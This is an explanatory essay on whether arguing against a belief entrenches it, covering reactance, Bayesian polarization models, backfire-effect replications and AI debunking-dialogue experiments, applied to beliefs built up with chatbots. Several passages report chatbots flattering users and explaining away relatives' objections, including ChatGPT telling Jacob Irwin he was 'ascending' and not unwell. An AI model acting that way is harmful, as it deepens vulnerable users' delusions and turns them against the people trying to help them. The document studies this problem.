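People sometimes resist because they feel pushed, whatever the arguments are. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm named this *reactance*, a motive to defend one's freedom to decide when someone seems to be taking it away. The theory predicts that a person told "you have to stop this" may become more attached to what they were told to stop.

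In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tried to measure reactance directly and found that it was best described as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts about the message. They used messages about flossing and heavy drinking, some in more controlling language than others. People who felt that a message threatened their freedom showed more reactance, which made them less favorable to the advice.

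Dillard and Shen, however, studied reactions to advice, not belief in a factual claim. A man whose wife orders him to stop talking to a chatbot may continue out of defiance while privately doubting what it tells him. People also refuse for other reasons. One interviewee told Yang and colleagues, "I won't stop using chatbots, because I'm too productive with them."

If reactance is what makes a belief firmer, the tone of a challenge should matter more than its content. Telling someone to "snap out of it" should entrench the belief more than patiently going through the theory line by line without giving orders. Debate itself might then be harmless if it were free of pressure. But Tormala and Petty's work implies that even a polite argument can make someone surer if it seems strong and the person thinks they have defeated it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the pressure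 and the apparent strength of the argument independently.

### Beliefs that predict disagreement

Some beliefs come with an explanation of why other people will reject them. ChatGPT, for example, told Brooks that people laugh at what threatens them. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that even a flawless reasoner with such a belief can become more certain of it after seeing apparent evidence against it.

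In a 1975 study by the psychologist C. Daniel Batson, participants read a story in which church leaders covered up new evidence against the claim that Jesus was the son of God. The less religious participants became less sure of their religious beliefs, and the more religious ones became surer. Batson thought the more religious participants might have been overcompensating for a threat.

Jern and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that people differ in how they think the world works. Someone with what they call a Christian worldview puts the probability that believers will face frequent challenges to their faith at 0.6 if Jesus was the son of God. Someone with a secular worldview puts that probability at 0.01. Both put it at 0.4 if he was not.

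Suppose one reader is 90% committed to the Christian worldview and another is 90% committed to the secular one. In the model, the first starts out 82% sure that Jesus was the son of God, and the second 18% sure. Applying the likelihood-ratio rule to the same story raises the first reader's confidence to about 87% and lowers the second's to about 14%, and neither has made a mistake. Jern and colleagues don't claim that Batson's participants reasoned this way, only that his results can't rule it out.

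In one experiment, 417 online participants were given a puzzle about a patient who had one of four invented diseases, which were divided into two classes. Participants saw how common each disease was and judged which class was more likely. They then saw two test results that pointed to opposite classes. For one group, the result that agreed with their first judgment indicated a common disease, and the other indicated a rare one. The best response for this group was to treat the rare result as an error and become more certain of their first judgment.

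When the researchers pointed out that the two tests couldn't both be accurate and asked which was more likely to be right, 43% of this group became surer, compared with 22% of a control group whose results named only the classes. Without that prompt, this group was still more likely than the control group to become surer, but the largest share, 40%, became less sure.

So prior beliefs do affect whether people dismiss contrary evidence, but many people soften their view even when the numbers support a firmer one. The puzzle also involved two conflicting test results in which nobody had a stake, and it did not test a belief that includes the expectation that others will criticize it. *Rational Irrationality* comes closer to a real dispute by fitting the same kind of model to experimental data on beliefs about climate change, to identify what makes people's views diverge.

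A chatbot can give someone a reason to expect disagreement that wasn't part of their original belief. One participant in the Stanford chat-log study by Moore and colleagues had been discussing whether AI is sentient. The chatbot persuaded this person that they were in danger because they had discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress." Anyone who accepts this will expect AI companies and their experts to deny that the chatbot is sentient, so even correct denials will do little to change that person's mind.

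### Taking the objection back to the chatbot

The same participant had brought the chatbot evidence against the belief, in the form of articles and accounts from people they knew, and the chatbot dismissed it. A relative who argues with the believer is also arguing with the chatbot, but hears only the believer's replies.

The best-documented case is that of Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old IT worker from Wisconsin who is on the autism spectrum and had no previous diagnosis of mental illness. The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025) draws on interviews and his chat log. Irwin asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel and became convinced he had made a breakthrough. At a family dinner in May 2025, his parents and sister questioned the theory and asked how he had tested it. He told them he had run everything by ChatGPT.

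At his birthday party soon afterwards, his mother suggested that something might be wrong with him. When Irwin told ChatGPT, it replied, "She thought you were spiraling," and then, "You were ascending." He asked whether he was unwell, and it said he was not by any clinical standard. Irwin later sued OpenAI. Steakin (2025), in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*, reports that the suit also alleges ChatGPT said his mother had looked at him "like you were still 12". OpenAI said that it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people toward real-world support.

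Two days after his birthday, Irwin was diagnosed in a hospital emergency room with a severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms. Mania alone can make someone certain of extraordinary things, so his case can't show how much the chatbot's replies added. But Irwin told The Wall Street Journal that he would have gone to his mother for help if ChatGPT had confirmed his fears. If he is right, her challenge had given him a real doubt, and ChatGPT's reply removed it. This also suggests that reactance was not the main problem, since he was still willing to turn to her.

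It is hard to say how common such exchanges are. In the Stanford logs, an average of 2.7% of each user's chatbot messages were coded as explaining away counterevidence, and 16 of the 19 users had at least five such messages. The code also covers counterevidence that didn't come from a relative. In one example, the chatbot said a failed first run meant only that testing was at an early stage, not that the user's idea was wrong. The figures may be badly off, because when human raters checked 20 messages for this code, the majority found no clear case.

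Some people bring the chatbot into the argument. Futurism describes a recording of a married couple in a car. One woman asks ChatGPT's voice mode leading questions about their relationship, and it responds by browbeating her wife. Their quarrel didn't involve a belief co-built with a chatbot, but a person defending one could use a chatbot in the same way.

### Five rounds of objection and rebuttal

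A person can become more certain of a belief when the belief predicts disagreement and a chatbot answers every objection to it. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose someone is 90% sure that their discovery is real, odds of 9 to 1. They expect most people to dismiss a real breakthrough, so they think their sister is 80% likely to object if the discovery is real and 95% likely to object if it isn't. If she objects, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84, which lowers the odds to about 7.6 to 1 and their confidence to 88%.

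They then give the objection to the chatbot, which writes a rebuttal. They consider this rebuttal 1.5 times as likely if the discovery is real as if it isn't. This raises the odds to about 11.4 to 1 and their confidence to 92%, higher than before the sister spoke. The table shows how their confidence changes over five such objections, with and without the chatbot's rebuttals.

| Round | After the objection | After the rebuttal | With objections only |
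|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 92% | 88% |
| 2 | 91% | 93% | 86% |
| 3 | 92% | 95% | 84% |
| 4 | 94% | 96% | 82% |
| 5 | 95% | 97% | 79% |

The sister's objections are reasonable evidence, and each one lowers the person's confidence when she makes it. But if she asked a week later, she would find the person more certain than before the argument, and she might conclude that arguing had backfired.

The result depends on how strongly the person expected disagreement, as well as on the rebuttal. If they had thought their sister only 30% likely to object to a real discovery, her first objection would have cut their confidence to 74%, and the rebuttal would have raised it only to 81%. With the original numbers, a round of objection and rebuttal leaves the person more certain whenever they give the rebuttal a likelihood ratio above about 1.19 (0.95 divided by 0.8).

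The calculation also treats every objection and every rebuttal as new evidence, but a sister and a chatbot both tend to repeat themselves. A careful reasoner would give less weight to each repetition, so their confidence would rise and fall more slowly.

### What the rebuttal is worth

The 1.5 is the most doubtful number in this example. A chatbot that always agrees with its user will rebut the sister's objection whether or not the discovery is real, so the likelihood ratio of its rebuttal is 1. Someone who knows this should give the rebuttal no weight and would end up at 79%, in the right-hand column of the table.

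To justify a ratio of 1.5, the chatbot could defend at most two-thirds of false discoveries, even if it defended every real one, because 1 divided by 1.5 is two-thirds. A user who has never seen the chatbot concede anything has little reason to believe it meets this standard.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst explains in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that an ideal Bayesian's beliefs can't drift in a direction the person could have predicted. Someone who is 88% sure and already knows that the chatbot's answer will make them 92% sure should either be 92% sure now or ignore the answer. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that this rules out many attempts to show that predictable polarization is rational, including those that rely on background beliefs, as Jern and colleagues' does. Their model can explain why one surprising story pushes two people apart, but a steady, predictable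 climb to 97% requires either an error or, as Dorst prefers, a different theory of rationality.

But people may well make the error. Many users don't know how readily a chatbot agrees, and in Chandra's simulation, even users who knew the chatbot might be flattering them sometimes spiraled. Like Brooks, Irwin told ChatGPT that it sounded like a hype man, but he still took its answers literally.

The chatbot's rebuttal can also contain a good reason, which deserves some weight even if the chatbot tends to flatter the user. If the sister says that nobody has tested the theory and the chatbot names a published test, the user can look up the test. This helps only when the user can check the answer. Brooks didn't know what his own code did, so he could not easily tell whether a technical reply was sound or only sounded impressive.

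Even a user who gives the chatbot's agreement no weight may accept its explanation of why someone objected. ChatGPT explained the brother's reaction by saying he hadn't been involved in the work, which was at least partly true, as Brooks could see. If Brooks disregarded his brother's reaction for that reason, his confidence would only return to where it had been before the visit. But nobody else outside the chat had been involved in the work either. If he used the same explanation to dismiss a mathematician with a much better argument, he would have become more resistant to later evidence without becoming surer of the theory.

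## Do corrections backfire? The first studies and the replications

If arguing against a belief often strengthened it, average belief in a claim should rise when experimenters correct it. Recent experiments have found that this is rare, at least for short corrections of political and health claims. After 2010, many journalists and researchers thought that experiments did show such a rise, but those experiments were much smaller.

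### A news story about missing weapons

In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) tested corrections inside a news story, where people usually encounter them. In the fall of 2005, 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock Associated Press article about a speech by President George W. Bush. Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists, which a reader could take to mean that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Some randomly chosen students also read a passage on the Duelfer Report, the official US investigation that found no stockpiles and no active weapons program.

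The students then rated, on a five-point scale, their agreement with a statement that Iraq had an active weapons program and large stockpiles just before the invasion, but that Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed the weapons before American forces arrived. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read no correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who read one. Among the other 97 students, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% with it. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who argue hard against unwelcome information can end up with more supporting reasons in mind than they started with.

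Only thirty-three people were split between the two groups, so a few different answers would have changed the result a good deal. The statement also included a reason why nobody found the weapons, so a conservative who had just read that investigators found nothing may have agreed more readily that Saddam had hidden them. ChatGPT gave Brooks a similar way to explain away criticism when it told him that people would laugh.

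In spring 2006 Nyhan and Reifler tried again with 197 students and a simpler question. The weapons correction made conservatives more accurate, and the researchers couldn't say why. By then the Bush administration had moved away from weapons as its reason for the war, and conservatives cared less about Iraq. The new wording may also have left less room for argument. The correction still seemed to fail among conservatives who called Iraq the country's most important problem, but there were only eight.

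A correction about taxes did backfire. Among 60 conservatives, the share who agreed that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue was 36% without the correction and 67% with it. Reading that Bush had not banned stem cell research barely changed how likely liberals were to think he had. Corrections worked no differently under a New York Times heading than under a Fox News one. A further experiment, about the war in Afghanistan, had no notable results. In total, backfire appeared in two of the five experiments, each time in a subgroup.

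### Larger samples and more topics

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the same effect on a far larger scale. The final version covers five experiments, more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, including the polarized ones where backfire seemed most likely. No correction backfired. In an earlier version, they had found backfire on one issue out of 36. According to the psychology blog Mind Hacks (*The backfire effect is elusive*, 2018), corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Politics still mattered somewhat. The researchers told Poynter (2016) that people were "extra happy" to accept a correction that contradicted the other side.

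In a summary also titled *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Flynn and Li report that the corrections came from neutral government sources. They take the findings to mean that most people avoid the mental effort of arguing with a correction. A chatbot can make those arguments for them.

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) reports three experiments. The researchers recorded people's opinions before giving them information, so that they could look separately at those whose opinions it contradicted.

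| Topic | People | What they saw | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 2,122, nationally representative | Graphs from an invented study | Evidence against stricter laws cut support among their supporters by 7 or 8 percentage points. Evidence in favor barely moved opponents. |
| Minimum wage | 1,169, recruited online | Two short videos | Two videos against an increase lowered supporters' preferred wage by about $1.70. Two in favor raised opponents' by about $0.60, which may be chance. |
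| Death penalty | 686, recruited online | Two summaries of invented research | Supporters and opponents both moved about one point on a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence, between the most negative and most positive evidence. |

The gun control experiment took place in June 2016, within weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando, when feelings were strong. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information, and 11 were statistically significant. In the two online experiments, the effects were smaller after ten days or more but still present. In a famous 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, students who read mixed evidence on the death penalty reported moving further toward the side they already favored. Guess and Coppock used materials from that study in their own death penalty experiment and found no such polarization.

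Backfire findings about vaccines have also failed to replicate. In a 2015 study, Nyhan and Reifler corrected a myth about the flu vaccine and found that people who worried about side effects became less willing to get it. The study found backfire in people's intentions, which can fall even when their beliefs become more accurate. Haglin repeated the study with the same methods in *The Limitations of the Backfire Effect* (2017) and found no backfire. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) describes a failed replication of a different study, in which presenting vaccine myths alongside the facts had strengthened belief in the myths. The replication added questions before the correction, used several questions for each belief, and tested people again a week later.

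Nyhan and Reifler then worked with Porter and Wood to test a correction of Donald Trump's claims about crime, as Nyhan recounted on WNYC Studios' *Walking Back the Backfire Effect*. The correction made people's beliefs about crime more accurate whichever candidate they supported, but it didn't change their support for Trump. Something similar could happen with a co-built belief. A man might admit that his sister has found a real mistake in his equations and still trust the chatbot that produced them.

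In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan concluded that backfire is "extremely rare in practice" and that readers had greatly overinterpreted the 2010 paper. Fact-checkers had reached the same view. Sippitt (2019), in *The Backfire Effect*, reviewed seven major experiments and called backfire the exception. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, excerpted by Skeptical Science, advises against withholding corrections for fear of backfire.

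### Four outcomes that people call backfire

Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, separate backfire from other disappointing outcomes, such as a correction that works at first and then fades. People often call all of these "backfire". The table shows four outcomes, with invented averages on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true).

| Outcome | Before | Just after | A month later |
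|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| No change | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fading correction | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Continued influence | 7 | 3 | 3, but people still reason from the claim |

The liberals who read about stem cell research did not change their beliefs. Nyhan's example of a correction that faded concerns the myth that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. When Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more people accepted that he was born in the country, but by 2012 the number had returned to its earlier level. Nyhan thinks false beliefs persist much more because corrections fade than because they backfire, especially when politicians and media outlets keep repeating the claim. Many people also never see the correction. Before the 2016 US election, only 3% of those who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

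A chatbot can repeat a claim more often than any politician. If a relative's argument weakens a person's belief on Sunday and the person spends the week talking to the chatbot, the belief may return to full strength by the next visit. The relative could only tell this from backfire by asking how sure the person was on Sunday night.

The *continued influence effect* is people's tendency to keep using a claim in their reasoning after a credible correction. Suppose someone reads in the news that cans of paint in a closet caused a warehouse fire, and later reads a correction saying the closet was empty. They may remember the correction and still mention paint when asked why there was so much smoke. Similarly, someone might accept that a chatbot invented a threat from a security agency but still feel watched, so the correction has only partly worked.

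Continued influence can become backfire if a correction makes people use a claim more than they would have without it. One suggested cause is familiarity. A fact-checker who denies that apricot seeds cure cancer has to mention the two together, and people tend to believe what sounds familiar. The evidence for this came mainly from an unpublished study of a flu vaccine flyer. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reported a small effect of this kind in its first experiment, among people who had never met the claim, but its experiments as a whole gave little support to the idea. Familiarity should matter even less for co-built beliefs, since a person who developed chronoarithmics with a chatbot already knows the idea when a relative mentions it.

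Distrust of the person making the correction may matter more. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) tested corrections of claims that readers hadn't seen before. Readers who distrusted the source of the correction relied on the false claim more in their open-ended answers, though not on rating scales. The result is limited, but someone whose chatbot has cast doubt on their family's motives may respond similarly when their family corrects them.

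### Noise that looks like backfire

Some of the backfire in published studies may come from poor measurement. Suppose a woman's belief in a claim is usually around 4 out of 10, but she is distracted and marks 1 on a survey. She then reads a correction, which lowers her real belief to 3. Three weeks later she marks 3. Her recorded belief has risen by two points, though her real belief fell by one.

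Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An unusually low answer is likely to be followed by a higher one, whatever happens in between. The problem is worse when researchers select a subgroup for its low first answers. Swire-Thompson and colleagues point to a 2015 vaccine experiment with 315 adults, in which the people who were most favorable to vaccines at the start seemed to become less favorable. The experimenters attributed this to regression to the mean.

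Measuring a belief with several questions is more reliable than using one, because the errors partly cancel out. In the studies that Swire-Thompson and colleagues reviewed, 37% of single-question measures showed backfire, against 8% of measures with several questions. Single questions accounted for 81% of backfire effects. Nyhan and Reifler's weapons experiment used one question. They asked it only after the article because people who have already given an answer tend to stick to it. But without an answer from before the article, nobody can check whether the two small groups of conservatives already differed.

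Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation directly in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. In two experiments, 388 and 532 people rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10. The claims ranged from the causes of the gender pay gap to whether Marmite, a British spread, is made from meat. One group read a correction after each claim and the other did not, and both rated the claims again three weeks later.

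In the first experiment, belief in a given claim rose by two points or more for an average of 12.65% of people who had read the correction, compared with 24.03% of people who had read no correction. Such rises were nearly twice as common without a correction, so looking only at the corrected group would wrongly suggest that one correction in eight backfired. The second experiment gave much the same result. Apparent backfire was greatest for claims on which uncorrected people's answers were least consistent over the three weeks. It was no greater for claims that people considered important or believed more strongly.

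That last finding compares claims, not people, so it doesn't show how a correction affects the rare participant who has built their life around a claim. The participants were also ordinary online volunteers. Inconsistent answers may come from people who have never made up their minds. Someone who has spent 300 hours on a theory probably has a settled view of it, so if their confidence rose after an argument, noise would be a less convincing explanation.

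### Beliefs and arguments that the replications left out

The replications show that people do not generally respond to a factual correction by believing the false claim more. This holds even for polarized issues and for the political groups that seemed most likely to react that way. A relative who says nothing because "facts always backfire" is relying on a finding that failed to replicate.

But these experiments mostly used a few sentences of text, or a short video, about claims that people had met elsewhere. The corrections came from a newspaper, a government agency or a researcher with no personal tie to the reader, and there was no chatbot to rebut them. A brother may be easier to trust than a newspaper, or years of quarrels may make him harder to trust. The experiments also measured belief in the claim but seldom how people responded to the next piece of evidence, and entrenchment involves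 both. Debunking dialogues are closer to a real argument, and they have mostly reduced false beliefs.

Guess and Coppock thought that insults might produce the polarization they had failed to find. *Confronting Core Issues* supports this. The researchers asked participants which political issues they cared about most, then had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write arguments against each person's position. People became more extreme only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. The study measured political attitudes, not factual beliefs, and participants read the abuse on a screen. Still, the result is some of the best evidence that attacking a deeply held view can strengthen it, and it fits the idea that people resist pressure more than they resist facts.

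### Finding the few who move the wrong way

After a correction, average confidence in a belief can fall even though some people become surer of it. If 90 people out of 100 lose 10 points of confidence and the other 10 gain 30, the average drops by 6 points and the correction looks like a success. Those 10 people are hard to identify because researchers can't observe how each person would have answered without the correction. Guess and Coppock describe several partial solutions.

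Researchers can look for backfire in subgroups where theory predicts it, such as strong partisans. They need to name the groups before seeing the data, since anyone who checks enough subgroups will find one that moved the wrong way by chance. They can also check whether answers become more spread out after a correction, as they might if some people move in the right direction and others in the wrong one. But answers can also spread out when everyone moves in the right direction by different amounts. In the minimum wage experiment, opinions varied more in one group that saw a video from each side than in a group that saw neutral videos, and either explanation could account for the difference.

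Guess and Coppock also used a statistical model to estimate each person's response from their party, earlier opinions and other traits. Among people who saw information in favor of a policy, 93% had an estimated effect in the direction of the information. Among those who saw information against it, 77% did. None of the estimates in the opposite direction was clearly different from zero. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* reports that ten new runs of the model gave figures between 97.7% and 99.6% in place of the 93%. However, the model can only distinguish people by measured traits, and nobody asked participants whether they had developed their opinions with a chatbot.

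A better test for co-built beliefs would follow the same people through many conversations. Each day, researchers could measure their confidence with several questions and randomly assign a relative either to raise an objection or to talk about something else. If one person's confidence regularly rose after objections but not after other conversations, chance would soon become an unlikely explanation. Someone who is already 99% sure can hardly become more confident, so researchers would also need to offer new evidence later and see whether people who had been through an argument were less willing to consider it.

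## Experiments in which an AI argues people out of false beliefs

Most corrections in the replications were short texts that were the same for every participant. A relative arguing about a co-built belief can instead listen to the person's reasons and answer them. Since 2024, psychologists have tested this kind of argument on thousands of people, with an AI doing the arguing. These debunking dialogues are a form of direct debate. They usually lower belief, often by a lot, and are the strongest evidence against a general rule of never arguing.

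### The original procedure

Many psychologists thought that people believe conspiracy theories to satisfy needs, such as a need for certainty or a need to feel unique, and that facts would therefore make little difference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections had been too weak. A committed believer often knows more about the theory than the skeptic does. Two people may also believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal can miss the ones that matter to the person reading it.

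Most later experiments copied their procedure, which has four steps:

1. A participant describes a conspiracy theory that they find convincing, and the evidence that led them to it.
2. An AI model condenses the description into one sentence. The participant rates that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
3. The model receives the participant's reasons and rating, with an instruction to change their mind. The two then exchange three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes on average in 2024.
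4. The participant rates the same sentence again.

A control group talked with the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

In the first of the two main experiments, which included 774 believers, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group. About 27% of the debunking group ended up below 50, on the "false" side of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. In the second, larger experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and the participants' belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. The effect was still clear when the researchers assumed that everyone who didn't return had fully reverted to their original belief.

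Conversations with the AI did not reliably lower belief among the roughly 1% of participants who named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's program of experiments on mind control. This is a small piece of evidence that participants were not just agreeing with whatever the AI told them, although the group was too small for a precise estimate. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

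### Which parts of the conversation matter

A conversation with an AI differs from a family argument in that the AI is patient and polite, may seem neutral, and knows a great deal. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments, with 2,193 believers in total, to find out which of these features lowers belief. The first changed one feature of the standard dialogue at a time, and the second compared the dialogue with a single message and with a chat about something else. Participants began with an average belief of a little over 80.

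| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| The AI informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants are in a "debate" with the AI | 11.9 |
| The AI persuades without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
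| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| One message that answers the participant's reasons | 11.8 |
| Chat about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

The debate version is the most direct evidence on whether arguing itself does harm. Participants who thought they were facing an opponent moved no less than the others, which counts against the idea that people resist because they feel pushed. However, the researchers changed only what they told participants about the conversation. The AI had the same instructions as in the standard dialogue, so nothing prompted it to be hostile. The result suggests that people can change their minds in what they see as a debate, but it is little evidence of how they respond to contempt, orders or an old family quarrel. The group was also small, and the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about six points.

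Only the version without facts did clearly worse. The model still told participants that their theory was false, but then used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its first messages, it asked them to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It averaged fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

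A worried relative who doesn't understand the theory can offer little except appeals without facts. Brooks's brother, for example, offered no facts about the mathematics. If such appeals generally entrenched beliefs, average belief in this group should have risen, but it fell by 3.8 points. The appeals may account for only part of that drop, since belief also fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment after a chat about an unrelated topic. On this evidence, arguing without facts usually has little effect on belief.

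Facts seemed to matter more than friendliness. When the researchers told the model to inform rather than persuade, it did much less to validate people and find common ground, yet belief fell just as far. Across the conversations, larger changes in belief were associated with more facts and citations of sources, but not with more rapport. However, the researchers were paying these participants to finish the survey. A relative may need rapport just to keep the other person in the conversation.

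A single message from the AI achieved an estimated 79% of the effect of the full dialogue. The AI wrote it in response to the participant's reasons, but had no further exchanges in which to wear the person down. A relative might therefore achieve a good deal with one carefully researched letter, as long as they first find out why the person believes the theory.

### Whether a human could do the same

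*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, by Boissin and colleagues (2025), tests whether people need to know they are talking to an AI for its arguments to change their beliefs. The experiment had 955 participants, some of whom believed they were talking to a human expert. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the changes in belief did not depend on whether people perceived the AI as a machine or a person.

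The result makes it less likely that debunking dialogues work because people consider machines impartial. *Just the Facts* suggests that humans might do about as well if they had comparable evidence at hand, although a stranger whom researchers present as an expert is very different from a brother.

In a Wall Street Journal interview that To Vima republished, Rand said that believers often bring up one piece of evidence after another, and that it is "really hard" to have an answer for each. He guesses that this is where many people fail. If so, that would explain much of what relatives report, even if arguing doesn't entrench beliefs. To keep arguing with Jacob Irwin, for example, his family would have needed to know some physics and to have read his chats with ChatGPT.

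Rand advises relatives to rehearse with the researchers' debunking chatbot, or to get the believer to talk to it directly. If the belief was co-built, the believer would then be consulting a second chatbot, as Brooks did with Gemini. His first attempt showed that this can go badly when the question is leading.

### People who moved less

The most relevant results are for people deeply attached to a belief. The 2024 experiments found smaller effects among people who considered the theory more important to their view of the world. Among those who rated it most important, the conversation lowered belief by 5.8 points more than the control chat did. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the difference was 9.8 points among people who rated their theory very or extremely important and 14.7 among the rest, but the gap between these groups could be due to chance. Commitment therefore probably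 weakens the effect, though it did not cancel or reverse it in either study.

Participants in the same experiment also reported whether their friends and relatives agreed with the theory. Among the quarter with the most agreement, the conversation still lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the control chat. Overall, more agreement did not reliably predict a smaller effect. But the researchers measured belief right after the conversation, before friends or relatives could reply to what the AI had written.

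Beliefs tied to identity can change too. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* describes a preregistered experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed such a theory. Talking with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced their belief compared with two control conditions. Participants who began with an unfavorable view of Jews also came to view them more favorably.

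*Just the Facts*, which pools three experiments with 2,594 people, reports that belief fell 2.1 points more for each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. People with fairly low trust still changed by 10.7 points more than similar people in the control groups. Someone who has spent weeks with a chatbot might be unusually receptive to another one, but they might equally trust only their own.

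One result does fit the worry that hearing bad arguments makes people harder to persuade later. People changed their beliefs less if they rated the arguments they had already heard against their theory as weak. The effect was 3.5 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in that rating. Inoculation would produce this pattern, but so would stubborn people judging every objection to be weak, including good ones. The researchers examined this trait after the fact, along with many others, and in their Bayesian analysis, the data were about as likely without the relationship as with it.

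The researchers also asked how many counterarguments people had heard and how often they had discussed the belief with someone who disagreed. Neither made a detectable difference to how much the AI persuaded them. If every argument gave believers useful practice in defending their belief, those with more experience should have been harder to persuade.

A large minority did not move toward the truth. In the first experiment, excluding the version without facts, 584 participants whose belief had fallen explained what had persuaded them. Another 474, or 45% of those who gave an explanation, explained why they were not persuaded. Their ratings had stayed the same or risen. The paper counts these two outcomes together, so the figure doesn't measure how many became surer. A few may have, like Tormala and Petty's students who thought they had resisted a strong case. Many of the 474 complained that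 the AI's answers lacked depth or evidence, and some thought it was biased.

### Beliefs with no ready-made rebuttal

The AI's advantage in these experiments is its knowledge. It can draw on plenty of material about the Kennedy assassination, but nobody had written anything about chronoarithmics. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested debunking in a situation a little closer to that one. They recruited people within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Almost nothing was public about the first gunman's motives, and only somewhat more about the second's.

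The two experiments included 472 and 1,042 people with conspiratorial views of the event. Some talked with Gemini about their theory, some read a list of 15 checked facts, and some had an unrelated chat. Talking about the theory lowered belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated chat in both experiments, and by about 6 points more than the list. Those effects are roughly half as large as the ones for older conspiracy theories, as one would expect if facts account for most of the persuasion.

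Because few facts were available about the Trump gunman, the model relied more on other approaches. It pointed out how much was unknown, recommended credible sources, and asked what evidence would support or undermine the person's suspicions. A relative who knows no mathematics could do the same. The question about evidence is also a step toward re-anchoring, because it may lead the person to something they can check outside the chat.

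The researchers caution that beliefs only a few days old may not yet have "hardened". The people who held them also had little supporting evidence. After three weeks, by contrast, Brooks had code, equations and a long list of applications, and he would have expected an opponent to address them.

An AI opponent can also get basic facts wrong. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model incorrectly wrote that Kirk had not been murdered. Excluding those conversations barely changed the averages. But a believer who catches such an error has good reason to discount what the AI wrote earlier.

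### How long the change lasts, and whether people learn to spot errors

The two-month result from 2024 may not hold for every kind of belief. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) tested debunking dialogues on psychological myths, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. The 375 participants either talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the myth they believed most strongly, read a textbook-style passage about it, or had an unrelated chat.

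Among the people who completed every survey, average belief in the dialogue group fell from 91 to 52, was 50 after ten days, and had risen to 57 after two months. In the textbook group, it fell from 93 to 62 and had risen to 66 after two months. By then the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance, although both still believed the myth less than the control group did. The dialogue did not change belief in the other myths in the survey.

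Debunking does not seem to make people better judges of new claims. In the Kirk experiment, Costello, Rabb and colleagues asked participants about a church shooting that had happened since, and those who had discussed their Kirk theory with the AI were just as likely as the others to suspect a conspiracy. After the Trump experiment, however, people from the debunking group were less suspicious about a second attempt on Trump's life two months later.

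Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people over a month. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with an AI that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new ones alone. Talking with the AI raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. But their accuracy on the new items they judged alone fell by 15.3 points from the first week to week four, mainly because they missed more fakes.

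The study had no group that practiced without AI, so tiredness or boredom may account for some of the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by less, and that drop may be due to chance. At the very least, a month of well-informed correction did not teach people to manage without it. A person who gives up one co-built belief because an AI argued well may be just as easily convinced by the next AI.

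### Correcting a belief that an AI has just strengthened

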